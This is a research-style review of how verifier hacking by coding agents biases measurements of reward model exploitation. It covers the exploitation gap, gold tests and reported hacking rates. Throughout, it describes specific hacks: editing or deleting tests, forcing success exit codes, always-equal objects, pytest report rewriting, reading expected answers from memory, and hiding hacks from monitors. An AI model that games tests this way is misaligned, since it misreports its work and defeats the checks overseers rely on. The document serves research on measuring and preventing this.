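# Verifier hacking as a confound in studies of reward model exploitation

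## How reward model exploitation is measured, and why code tests serve as the gold standard

Reward model exploitation occurs when a language model learns during training to score well with a reward model without getting better at its task. A reward model is a learned model that grades answers automatically, and it makes mistakes. Training reinforces an answer that gets a high score by mistake as much as one that deserves it, so the harder developers optimize for the score, the more overrated answers the language model produces.

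To measure reward model exploitation, researchers need a second judgment of the same answers that they trust more than the reward model's. In programming, they usually get it from tests, which run a submitted program and compare its output with the expected answer. If the reward model accepts many programs that the tests reject, researchers attribute the difference to exploitation. But the model writing the programs can also pass by manipulating the tests or the grading process instead of solving the task, which is called verifier hacking. A study that counts these programs as correct can report little exploitation when there is a lot.

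### Optimizing a policy against a score

The policy is the language model being optimized. It writes an answer to a task, usually a different one each time it is asked, and the reward model gives each answer a score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains the standard way to build a reward model. Engineers add a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a single number, then train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. A variant for reasoning tasks is trained on answers labelled right or wrong and predicts whether a new answer is correct. Developers can also instruct a general-purpose language model to grade answers, and they usually call such a model a judge.

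In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a task, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Then the cycle repeats. Best-of-N selection doesn't change the policy. It samples N answers to a task from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimization, because there are more answers to select from, including more that the reward model overrates.

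Many training experiments on code use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each task, the policy generates a group of answers, perhaps eight. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly the update makes that answer more or less likely. If all eight answers get the same reward, every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. If one answer passes and seven fail, the passing answer's reward is about two and a half standard deviations above the average, so the update strongly reinforces that answer regardless of how it passed.

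### The 2022 measurement with a gold reward model

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) reported an early sign of reward model exploitation. Its "verifiers" are models trained to score solutions, which would now be called reward models. A verifier with 6 billion parameters scored many candidate solutions to each school mathematics problem and picked the one it scored highest. Performance improved up to about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall, probably because a wide enough search turns up wrong solutions that fool the verifier.

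Measuring that rise and fall with human judgments would have been expensive because so many were needed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. The researchers collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies, using best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

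The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. Gao and his co-authors found simple formulas for the gold curve. They measured how far optimization had moved the policy by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions (here, the policy's outputs before and after). With R for the gold score:

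- for best-of-N selection, R(d) = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α captures the early gains and β the losses that overtake them. Setting the derivative of the best-of-N formula to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β). β shrank as the proxy reward model grew, so larger reward models withstood more optimization. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the data to N = 60,000.

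Later work borrowed both the curves and the practice of subtracting the gold score from the proxy score. Gao and colleagues shifted all scores so that the unoptimized policy averaged zero on both scales. They took the gap that opened during optimization as a sign of how far the policy exploited the proxy. The gap was almost the same for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

Their gap reflects the mismatch between the proxy and the gold labels. A second mismatch, between the gold labels and what people actually want, produces over-optimization of its own, and they named its absence from the design as the main limitation of the work. Their numbers could not have shown it, because they stipulated that the gold model was right. They also warned that their policies were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, and that the fitted laws might break down with more capable ones. Their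 setup, in which the policy writes text and a separate model scores it, gave them no reason to worry about manipulation of the gold labels.

### Why later studies moved to mathematics and code

Researchers use a gold reward model for convenience. Satisfying it is not the ultimate goal, and it has blind spots that a proxy trained on its labels may well inherit. Mathematics and code seem to offer a better standard, because a program can check whether an answer is right. It can check every answer a training run produces, even millions of them, with little compute.

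A program that grades code has to execute the submission, because comparing its text with a reference solution does not work. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) plotted the share of samples that solved a task against BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap, and found little correlation. Two programs can behave identically but share few phrases, for instance because their variables have different names.

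Developers had adopted executable checks for a closely related reason. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model partly on rewards from fixed rules, including test cases for programming problems, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls this approach "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". For the reasoning model that followed, DeepSeek used no learned reward models on reasoning tasks because, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, it had seen reward hacking of such models in large-scale training. Lambert likewise writes that most setups for mathematics and code don't use a reward model because policies are "robust to over-optimization in these domains". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the more careful claim that a deterministic check removes reward model error, and that the only remaining failure is an answer that passes without being correct.

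Confidence in code tests carried over from training into measurement, where researchers usually call the tests "exact". The word can mean that the check is deterministic, with no learned part, so the same program should get the same verdict each time. It can also mean that the verdict is true. A study that subtracts test results from reward model scores must have true verdicts, and a deterministic test suite can still give false ones.

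Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* how easy it is to confuse the two meanings of "exact". They write in the abstract that "In mathematics and code the verifier is exact," but when discussing earlier audits of code tests, they object that those studies could not measure what a policy had learned from a faulty verifier, because the gold signal was "again a test suite or a human". To get exactness in the stronger sense, their own experiment used access-control rules over a space of 124,416 possible requests, small enough for a program to work out every valid reason for every decision. This let them observe a policy reaching 0.940 on a flawed reward while the true score of its explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Ordinary programming tasks have far too many possible inputs for this method. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) counts unit tests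 among the imperfect rewards. It also includes mathematics, because answer checkers typically ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer.

### From a submission to a recorded pass

Austin and his co-authors built Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), one of the standard sets of small programming tasks. Crowdworkers wrote its 974 Python tasks, each with a reference solution and three tests. One task asks for a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. The tests require the function to return False for 70 and 23, and True for 73.

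The policy receives the description and the three tests and returns a program. The largest model in the study, with 137 billion parameters, wrote a function that reverses the digits of n, doubles the result, subtracts one and checks whether the outcome equals n. A typical grading script would add the three tests below this function and run the file. For 70, the reverse is 7 and the outcome is 13, so the function returns False. For 23, the reverse is 32 and the outcome is 63, so it returns False again. For 73, the reverse is 37 and the outcome is 73, so it returns True. No test raises an error, so the process ends with exit code 0, which conventionally signals success, and the script records a 1. If any test had failed, Python would have stopped with an error and a different exit code, and the script would have recorded a 0.

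The verifier consists of the tests, the code that runs them and the step that reads the result. The 1 is the gold score recorded for this submission. A reward model would typically have read the program without running it and given it a separate score.

The record is right in this case because the function does what the task asks, but the tests check only three numbers. A function that returned True for 73 and False for everything else would have earned the same score of 1, even though it would be wrong about the number 1, which also has the property. Austin and colleagues made a rough estimate of how often programs that pass are wrong. They wrote harder tests for 50 of their test problems. The model had solved 33 of the 50 by the original tests, and four of those solutions, about 12%, failed the harder ones. The sample is small, and the harder tests can miss errors too. But the result shows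 that some programs passed without being correct even before anyone trained a policy hard against such tests.

### Three shares and the question they raise

Three quantities are enough to describe what a study of this kind measures. Take a batch of submissions.

- **P** is the share that the reward model accepts. Where the reward model returns a graded score, researchers either set a cut-off or use the average score in its place.
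- **G** is the share that passes according to the recorded gold.
- **T** is the share that is truly correct, meaning that the program does what the task asks.

Studies measure P − G, called the exploitation gap or hacking gap, as a stand-in for P − T. If the reward model accepts 80 programs out of 100 (P), the tests pass 60 (G) and only 50 are correct (T), the reported gap is 20 points but the real one is 30. A gap alone does not prove exploitation, since a lenient reward model accepts some incorrect programs even before any optimization. The evidence for exploitation is the gap's growth as optimization proceeds.

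Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, applied the 2022 design to code almost unchanged, using executed tests as the gold standard. In their best-of-N experiment, a language model judged programs without running them. They divided the test score of the judge's pick by that of the best candidate. On MBPP, this ratio fell from 0.835 with two candidates to 0.729 with 32, so the judge's pick fell further short of the best candidate as the number of candidates grew. The ratio fell less with a stronger judge.

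They also used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a simple reward model, fitted once and then frozen. The average proxy score rose from 0.442 to 0.615. The executed score peaked at 0.617, then fell to 0.063 as the policy settled on degenerate answers about 17 tokens long. A few undeserved passes would make little difference to a final gap of 0.552.

In the comparison run, the policy trained directly on the test results and finished with an executed score of 0.460. Its gap was exactly zero because the tests supplied both the reward and the gold, which made P and G the same number. The gap would have been zero even if every pass had been fake.

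Reddy and Karmakar describe execution as an "incorruptible" gold standard, but they later concede that an agent could attack the apparatus that runs the tests. They report that none of the deceptive programs they found had done so, though they do not expect that to last as models improve. However, their search would have missed any program that had successfully attacked the tests, because they looked for programs with high judge ratings and low test scores, and a successful attack would have produced a high test score.

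In the 2022 design, the policy could not game the gold score G, which was true by definition and out of the policy's reach. But a coding agent that can edit files and run commands may be working on the same machine as its tests, which raises the question of what happens to P − G when G can also be gamed.

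## What counts as hacking the verifier

To work out how a gamed G affects the exploitation gap, researchers first need a rule for deciding which passes are gamed. Verifier hacking means passing without solving the task, either by interfering with the tests or grading process, or by writing a program around the tests' known contents. In both cases, the study records a 1 for a program that doesn't do what the task asks.

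Most researchers call verifier hacking "reward hacking", a broader term that also covers fooling a learned reward model. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do, applies the broader term to any kind of cheating on a task, even in evaluations where the model earns no reward. Researchers who compare a reward model with tests need the narrower term, "verifier hacking", because they have to know which of the two scorers went wrong.

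### Three ways to pass without solving the task

Special-casing means writing a program that returns the expected answers for known test inputs without solving the general problem. The function that returns True only for 73 would be an example if a policy wrote it after reading the three MBPP tests. The tests run as their author intended, and the script correctly records that they passed. The mistake is to conclude from three inputs that the function works for all the others.

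A program can also copy the expected answers while it runs. METR asked o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to write a fast routine for a graphics processor, and the scoring code compared the routine's output with a correct answer it had already computed. o3 wrote a routine that searched the running process for that answer and returned it. The routine also disabled a function the scoring code needed for timing, so it appeared to take almost no time.

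Tampering means changing the tests, the code that runs them or the reported result, and it includes interfering with the timer. The most obvious method is editing a test. If a test's expected output is 40 and the program returns 38, an agent with write access to the test file can change the 40 to 38, and the test passes. The grader still compares the two values, but the agent chose the expected one. The agent could also replace the whole file or delete the failing test.

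A policy can also leave the test file alone and make the test runner report a pass. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied three hacks of this kind in pytest, a widely used program for running Python tests:

- The submission ends the process with a success code before pytest records any failure. The grader reads the code as a pass, although the tests never finished.
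- The submission returns an object that compares equal to everything. The tests run to the end, but every comparison comes out true, whatever the right answer is.
- The submission includes a configuration file that pytest loads automatically. The tests run and fail, and code in the file then changes the report so that they appear to have passed.

METR saw o3 use similar methods. In one task, it redefined equality in PyTorch, the machine learning library the scorer relied on. In a programming contest task, it replaced the solution-checking function with one that always reported success.

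A defense against tampering may not prevent special-casing. Hu and colleagues checked submissions with a second, stricter grader that didn't use pytest. It called the submitted function directly in a separate process, on the same test inputs, and compared the answers as text. None of the three pytest hacks works against this grader, but hard-coded answers do, because the inputs haven't changed. For two of the four models the researchers trained, hard-coding accounted for most of the passes on the stricter grader.

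### Errors that look similar

In reward model exploitation, the learned scorer is wrong and the tests are right, so P − G reveals the error. When a policy hacks the verifier, a wrong program passes the tests, whether or not the reward model also accepts it.

When tests wrongly pass a hacked program, a learned scorer that sees the results can wrongly approve it too. Hu and colleagues had language models review submissions and decide whether to release them. The reviewers blocked most hacked programs, but most reviewers let more through when they saw that the tests had passed.

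A weak-test pass is a wrong program, written as an honest attempt, that passes because the tests don't cover its error. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a benchmark of software projects. An agent added a way to assign values to selected elements of an array, but its code went wrong when assigning an array to a reversed slice of itself, which the tests never tried.

Another submission to the same benchmark goes beyond honest error. The tests checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. To guarantee this, the agent's code truncated the first file, leaving it invalid, and a comment in the code read "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". The weak test made it possible to pass this way, but the submission still counts as verifier hacking because the truncation serves no purpose except to satisfy the test. The hack resembles special-casing,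 but it fits the output to what the test measures rather than to particular inputs.

Agents can also find a published fix for a bug and copy it. The program may then be correct, in which case G and T agree, but the score overstates what the agent can do by itself. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says in its report on reward hacking in coding benchmarks that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91.2% of a benchmark's tasks in the standard set-up and 82.0% in a stricter one.

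| | Reward model accepts | Tests pass | Program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model exploitation | Yes | No | No |
| Weak-test pass | Yes or no | Yes | No |
| Verifier hacking | Yes or no | Yes | No |
| Retrieved fix | Yes or no | Yes | Usually |

A submission that passes only because the tests are weak gets the same verdict as one that hacks the verifier, so telling them apart requires inspecting the code or what the agent did. Yao and colleagues found that 1,545 of 4,487 passing submissions (34.4%) violated a requirement of their task. That figure includes both oversights and hacks, so it can't be used as a hacking rate.

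### Hard cases

Suppose a policy solves a task correctly and also adds code that would force a pass. The program would have passed without that code, so the recorded 1 is correct. But GRPO reinforces the extra code along with the rest of the answer, so the policy may later produce it on a task it can't solve.

An agent that deletes a test file may call this clean-up, and that may be true. If the agent wrote the file as a scratch test, deleting it doesn't affect grading. But if the file was one of the official tests and the grader runs only the tests that remain, the deletion removes any failures the file would have produced. Restoring the file and rerunning the tests shows whether the pass depended on the deletion. Researchers need only this result to correct G, because an undeserved pass inflates G whatever the agent's motive.

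Motive matters when the question is whether a policy tends to cheat, but it can be hard to establish. Sometimes a model gives a clear answer, as when METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for one hack adhered to the user's intention and it answered "no" every time. But Hu and colleagues had another language model compare hacked submissions with the reasoning written before them. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, almost all of the reasoning either left out the hack or presented it as legitimate, compared with about 30% for the two Qwen models. An agent's explanation for deleting a file is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

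Heuristics are difficult for a different reason. A program meant to recognize prime numbers might only check whether a few small primes divide the input. It gives the right answer for most numbers and may pass every test. If the policy chose the rule as a reasonable approximation, this is a weak-test pass. If it chose the rule because it happens to work on the tested numbers, it is special-casing. New inputs drawn from the task description help tell the two apart, because a program that only stores the test answers should fail on many of them, while a reasonable heuristic should handle most.

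Many programs are neither clearly legitimate nor clearly hacks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that its author calls very tentative, describes a task with known scoring flaws in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had to make a program run faster. The model moved an unusual amount of work outside the function that the grader measured, and it tailored some of its optimizations to the evaluation data. Programmers routinely tune code to the data they expect, and no sharp line separates that from tuning it to the test, so researchers have to choose a cut-off and state it.

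In some tasks the tests are wrong. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark from 2025, contains programming tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, so a program can pass only by hacking, for instance by hard-coding a wrong answer that a test requires. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B working on such tasks. They labelled where the model hacked and where it declined to, typically by accepting that the tests would fail. A correct program gets a 0 on these tasks, so G is too low for honest submissions and too high for hacked ones. An agent might also correct the faulty test and tell the user. Its program would then be right and its pass deserved, even though it had changed the tests.

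The definition also assumes that everyone agrees on what the task is. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its ability to play chess, and left a chess engine available to it. The model used the engine in all 20 attempts. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, the model didn't use the engine in any of five attempts. Under the original wording, a reader could reasonably argue that using the available tools was part of the ability being measured. Coding tasks have the same problem whenever the instructions don't say what an agent may change.

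### Why attempts and undeserved passes need separate counts

An attempt to hack the verifier shows how the policy behaves, but it makes G wrong only if it produces an undeserved pass. Suppose ten of 100 submissions contain code intended to force a pass. In three, the code doesn't work and the program fails. Another two are correct programs anyway, and the other five are wrong programs that pass. The attempt rate is 10%, but G is only five points too high. Subtracting all ten attempts from G would remove three passes that were never recorded and two that the policy had earned.

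METR found far more hacks when it looked beyond high-scoring runs. Its staff first searched runs with unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found hacks. The first search had missed many attempts because they failed. METR also counted some attempts that could never have succeeded. In one task, the agent often wrongly assumed it had access to the answers to a set of contest problems and tried to write code to read them. METR classed this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but acknowledged that looking for answers that don't exist isn't clearly cheating.

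Developers sometimes publish counts of both attempts and successes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document released with the model in April 2026, did so for one category of unwanted behavior during training. According to *Section 4a*, part of an online summary of the card, attempts appeared in about 0.05% of training episodes and successful attempts in about 0.01%.

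Even "attempt" needs a definition, since a model may consider a hack and reject it. Meek and colleagues used a language model to label hacking in the transcripts, but some of the labelled passages only discussed a hack, so they had to add a second round of checks when selecting training examples.

To identify undeserved passes, Hu and colleagues required three things of a submission before they called it a confirmed hack:

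1. A detector finds one of the three pytest hacks in the code.
2. The submission passes the ordinary pytest grader.
3. It fails the stricter grader.

A flag from the detector doesn't by itself show that a program hacked the verifier, because the suspicious code may never run, may have no effect, or may accompany a correct solution. Disagreement between the graders doesn't show it either, because the stricter grader may reject a program for an unrelated reason. Even if a program is flagged, passes the more lenient grader and fails the stricter one, that doesn't prove the hack caused the pass, since the hack may do nothing and the program may fail the stricter grader for some other reason.

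The researchers therefore checked by hand a random sample of 400 confirmed hacks, 200 that forced a success code and 200 that altered the test report. All 400 were real, so the error rate among such labels is very probably below 1% (the usual 95% upper bound is 3/400, or 0.75%). The check covered only submissions that already had the label, so it doesn't measure how many hacks the rule missed. The rule misses special-casing, because hard-coded answers pass both graders. The count of confirmed hacks is therefore a reliable count of the pytest hacks the rule identifies, but it understates the total amount of verifier hacking.

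### How often models hack verifiers

Measured rates of hacking range from under 1% to 100%, depending largely on the task. METR tested an early version of o3 on two collections of tasks before OpenAI released the model in 2025. On HCAST, which consists mainly of software tasks, METR found hacking in 0.7% of runs. On one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, o3 eventually hacked in every run. Across all tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, possibly because o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have suggested the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran the model with different supporting software on the two collections. These rates include failed attempts, so they don't show how much hacking raised the scores.

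Counts of hacks may also be too low. METR used a language model to flag suspicious runs on HCAST, which people then reviewed. On a set of RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model, it compared this method with the search for unusually high scores. Together the two methods found five hacks, of which the language model missed one and the search for high scores missed two.

Impossible tasks give a cleaner measurement because every pass is a hack. Anthropic's April 2026 card reports dedicated reward hacking tests separately from its monitoring of training. *Reward Hacking*, another part of the online summary, reports that Claude Mythos Preview hacked on 37.5% of impossible coding problems with no special instructions and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to hack. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Qwen3.5-27B hacked successfully in 42 of 103 transcripts that Meek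 and colleagues used. These figures don't estimate how often a model hacks in ordinary work, where it can often pass honestly.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, again covers both reward hacking during training and impossible tasks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. In peralice's tests, which offered models many kinds of shortcuts, not only gameable code tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But its rate may depend on whether it detects that it is being tested. In one environment it took the shortcut in 34% of runs, and in 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. If this result holds up, a low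 rate in an obvious test could hide a higher one in training or everyday use.

Examples from other models can have an even larger effect. Hu and colleagues gave coding models ten passing programs written by a model that had learned to hack in training, then asked them to solve new tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. In a related experiment, the coding models other than GPT-5.5 received only a written plan from a model with no such training, and none produced a confirmed hack on the first attempt.

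Developers can train a model not to hack by penalizing it whenever a monitor catches it, but this makes the measured hacking rate harder to interpret. METR cites Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, who found that strong training pressure of this kind can teach a model to keep hacking while evading the monitor. A fall in detected hacks after such training could mean that the model hacks less or that it hides its hacks better. Undetected hacks remain in G as ordinary passes.

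## How verifier hacking distorts the measured exploitation of a reward model

An undetected hack adds a pass to the recorded gold without adding a correct program. Let h be the share of submissions that are wrong but pass, and f the share that are correct but fail. Then

G = T + h − f

and subtracting both sides from P gives

P − G = (P − T) − (h − f).

Each point of h therefore lowers the reported gap by one point relative to the actual exploitation, and each point of f raises it by one point. The identity holds for any batch of submissions, regardless of why a wrong program passed, so h includes programs that passed because the tests were weak as well as hacks.

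Over-strict tests are a common source of f. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks taken from real software projects. In one task, the tests rely on a private method that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix without that method fails. The audit found tests that reject correct fixes in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%). This percentage isn't a measure of f, because such tests may reject only some correct fixes. The tasks that the researchers repaired give a better idea of the size of f. When they added the missing requirement to the description, a 9-billion-parameter model passed an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts. Up to a quarter of its attempts on those tasks may therefore have failed because the description omitted a requirement.

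If h and f happen to be equal, the measured gap is correct, but the individual verdicts are still wrong. This matters to anyone who trains a reward model on those verdicts or scores one against them individually.

Researchers usually look for growth in the gap, which a constant error doesn't affect. If h − f is 0.10 at both the first and last checkpoints, it cancels when they subtract one gap from the other. The distortion comes from a change in h during optimization.

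The distortion also has an upper limit, because h can't exceed G, which counts all passes, deserved or not. Reddy and Karmakar's policy finished with an executed score of 0.063, so hacking could have hidden at most 6.3 points of exploitation in that run. In a study that reports a G of 0.70, the limit is 70 points. The studies most exposed to the problem are therefore those with a high gold score and a small gap, which appear to show little exploitation.

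### Two reward models and one contaminated gold

Researchers also use tests to decide which of two reward models is better. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 submissions, 400 are correct and pass, 200 are hacks that pass, and 400 are wrong and fail. T is 0.40 and G is 0.60. Reward models A and B each accept 380 of the correct programs and 220 of the programs that fail. A also accepts all 200 hacks, while B rejects them all.

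A reward model's true-positive rate is the share of good programs it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of bad programs it accepts. Both rates depend on which programs count as good.

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate, recorded gold | 580/600 = 0.97 | 380/600 = 0.63 |
| False-positive rate, recorded gold | 220/400 = 0.55 | 220/400 = 0.55 |
| True-positive rate, truth | 380/400 = 0.95 | 380/400 = 0.95 |
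| False-positive rate, truth | 420/600 = 0.70 | 220/600 = 0.37 |
| Reported gap, P − G | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| True gap, P − T | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A and B recognize correct programs equally well, but A accepts nearly twice as many incorrect ones. The recorded gold labels make A look clearly better, because A accepts more of the programs labeled correct and no more of those labeled incorrect. A agrees with the recorded labels on 76% of submissions and B on 56%. When measured against whether the programs are actually correct, agreement is 56% for A and 76% for B.

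The gap is more reliable than the rates for comparing the two models. The hacks lower both gaps by 0.20, so A's is still larger, although B now appears to have none. But the order is preserved only because both models graded the same batch. If each reward model trains its own policy, h can differ between the two policies. Suppose A's policy ends with a true gap of 0.40 and an h of 0.30, while B's ends with a true gap of 0.20 and an h of 0.05. The reported gaps are then 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B, so A looks better on this measure too.

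Suppose developers use the two models to filter the original batch and keep whatever each accepts. Of B's selection, 63.3% is correct, compared with only 47.5% of A's. But A seems the better filter when judged by the tests, because 72.5% of its selection passes them, compared with 63.3% of B's.

The counts are invented, but researchers do choose reward models this way. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, compared reward models for software tasks on three measures:

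- how many tasks pass when the reward model picks the best of up to 32 attempts;
- the AUC, which is the chance that the reward model scores a passing attempt above a failing one;
- calibration, or how closely the scores match the actual pass rates.

Using more than the first measure was justified, because two reward models improved selection by almost the same amount (4.7 and 4.5 points), but their AUCs differed by 0.095, and training against the weaker one eventually collapsed. However, all three measures depend on the test verdicts being correct. If hacks were common among the attempts, a reward model like A could score better on all three.

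Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they judge a new diagnostic test against an imperfect older one. If they know the older test's error rates, they can sometimes correct for them. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compared two correction methods in simulations. The better one, by Staquet and colleagues, recovered the true accuracy when the two tests' errors were independent, but neither method worked when the errors were substantially correlated.

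A's errors in the example are correlated with those of the tests, since A accepts all 200 of the wrong programs that pass the tests but only 220 of the 400 that fail them. Given the tests' exact error rates, Staquet's formula puts A's true-positive rate at 1.18, which is impossible, and B's at 0.68, so A still ranks first despite being the worse model. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example of the same effect, in which a test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96% because its errors are correlated with those of the reference test.

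A reward model can also seem to change when it hasn't. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* shows that, with an imperfect reference, measured accuracy shifts with the share of true cases in the sample. Hacks have a similar effect. B's measured true-positive rate would be 0.95 in a batch without hacks and 0.63 in one where 200 of the wrong programs are hacks that pass the verifier. A researcher who tracked this rate during training might conclude that the policy had learned to cause errors in B, when B was correctly rejecting every hack.

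### A hidden decline in correctness

Many reward models return scores that aren't probabilities. The zero point of such a score is arbitrary, so subtracting a pass rate from it gives a meaningless number. In these cases, researchers track the gold score on its own and look for the pattern Gao and colleagues found, in which the gold score falls while the reward model's score keeps rising.

Verifier hacking can remove the fall from the recorded curve. If T drops from 0.50 to 0.40 during optimization while h rises from 0 to 0.15, and f is zero, G rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The curve looks like successful training even though the policy has lost a fifth of its correct answers.

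Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so f is zero, and write q for the share of passing answers that are wrong, which is h/G. Then T = G(1 − q), and its rate of change is

T′ = (1 − q)G′ − Gq′.

The first term is the correctness gained because more answers pass, and the second is the correctness lost because more of the passing answers are wrong. When G rises but the second term is larger, correctness falls despite the higher score. In the example, the loss from q rising from 0 to 0.27 far outweighs the gain from a five-point rise in G. Moya and colleagues studied policies trained on the verifier's own reward, but this equation is an identity, so it holds whatever the policy is trained on.

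The same error can distort a fitted curve without spoiling the fit. Suppose true correctness, measured from its starting value, follows the best-of-N formula d(α − βd), and h grows as γd². The recorded gold then follows the same formula with β − γ in place of β. If γ is half of β, the recorded peak is at d = α/β, twice as far out as the true peak at α/(2β). At α/β, the true curve has fallen all the way back to its starting value, so researchers who stopped at the recorded peak would have lost the entire gain. (The quadratic growth of h is an assumption that keeps the algebra simple, not a measured result.)

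If verifier hacking hides a fall in the gold score, researchers may also wrongly conclude that the reward model's errors are simple random noise. Gao and colleagues showed that with such noise, the gold score would keep rising with the reward model's score, only more slowly. Their gold score fell, so they concluded that something else was at work.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports something close to a hidden decline. The team trained a version of Qwen-Turbo on software tasks, with tests as the reward, and used a monitor to flag attempts that took shortcuts. The pass rate could stay high even as the share of passes without a flag fell sharply late in training. That share isn't T, because the monitor also flags agents that look up a published fix, which may well be correct.

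### Why a policy trained on a reward model would hack the tests

The argument so far has assumed that h rises when developers optimize a policy against a reward model. This assumption needs a justification, because a policy whose only reward comes from a model that reads its code gains nothing by passing the tests or by faking a pass.

One reason is that developers often combine the verifier's reward with the reward model's score. Shum and colleagues added their reward model's score, which runs from 0 to 1, to a base amount: 1 if the tests passed, 0 if the agent finished but the tests failed, and −0.5 if it didn't finish. A hack that passes the tests therefore gets at least 1, the most an honest failure can get, even if the reward model gives the hack a very low score. If the reward model scores the hack highly, the total is nearly 2. The mixed reward worked well by the usual measure, with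 a pass rate of 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of software tasks, against 51.8% for training on tests alone.

The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) warns against weighted sums in which a high model score can make up for failed tests. It recommends using the test results to gate, calibrate or filter the model's score. The strictest version counts the score only when the program passes the tests. This prevents a policy from earning reward with attractive code that doesn't work, but because all reward then depends on passing, the policy has more incentive to fake a pass.

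A policy may also have learned to hack verifiers before a study begins, since developers have trained several recent coding models on test results. Such a policy may continue to hack under a new reward that doesn't discourage it. Moya and colleagues cite experiments in which reinforcement learning amplified hacks that models had learned in earlier fine-tuning. Best-of-N selection doesn't change the policy, so any hacks it selects must be ones the policy could already produce.

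Even without a reward for passing visible tests, a policy may treat the tests in its prompt as the specification and write code that handles only those inputs. An automated review of the Qwen Team's training data found overfitting to visible tests in 30% of attempts.

The reward model may also score hacked code too highly. Shum and colleagues trained theirs on agents' attempts, which they labelled as resolved or unresolved according to the tests. Any hacked pass in that data would have been labelled "resolved", which would have trained the reward model to give similar code high scores. Some of the attempts were on SWE-Gym tasks. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 distinct passing patches for the SWE-Gym tasks that survived their audit, and at least 26.1% were wrong. Most of the wrong patches were written by a different model and passed because the tests were weak, so the figure isn't an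 error rate for Shum's data. But a wrong label affects a reward model's training in the same way whether the code was a hack or an honest mistake.

The 2022 experiments also trained the proxy on the gold's labels, which was harmless there because the gold was true by definition. In code, a reward model trained this way can learn the gold's errors, and errors that both scorers make don't show up in P − G. Selection then increases the share of hacks, which in the example above rises from 20% of the batch to 25% of what A accepts.

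When the tests are the only training reward, there is no learned reward model to study. Verifier hacking is then the subject of the research rather than a confound, and h is what researchers want to measure. The Qwen Team's experiment, which is of this kind, shows that optimization can raise the share of suspect passes, but it doesn't show how large the bias is in studies of learned reward models. Measuring that bias would require a learned reward model, tests that the policy can game, and an independent measure of correctness. None of the experiments described so far has all three.

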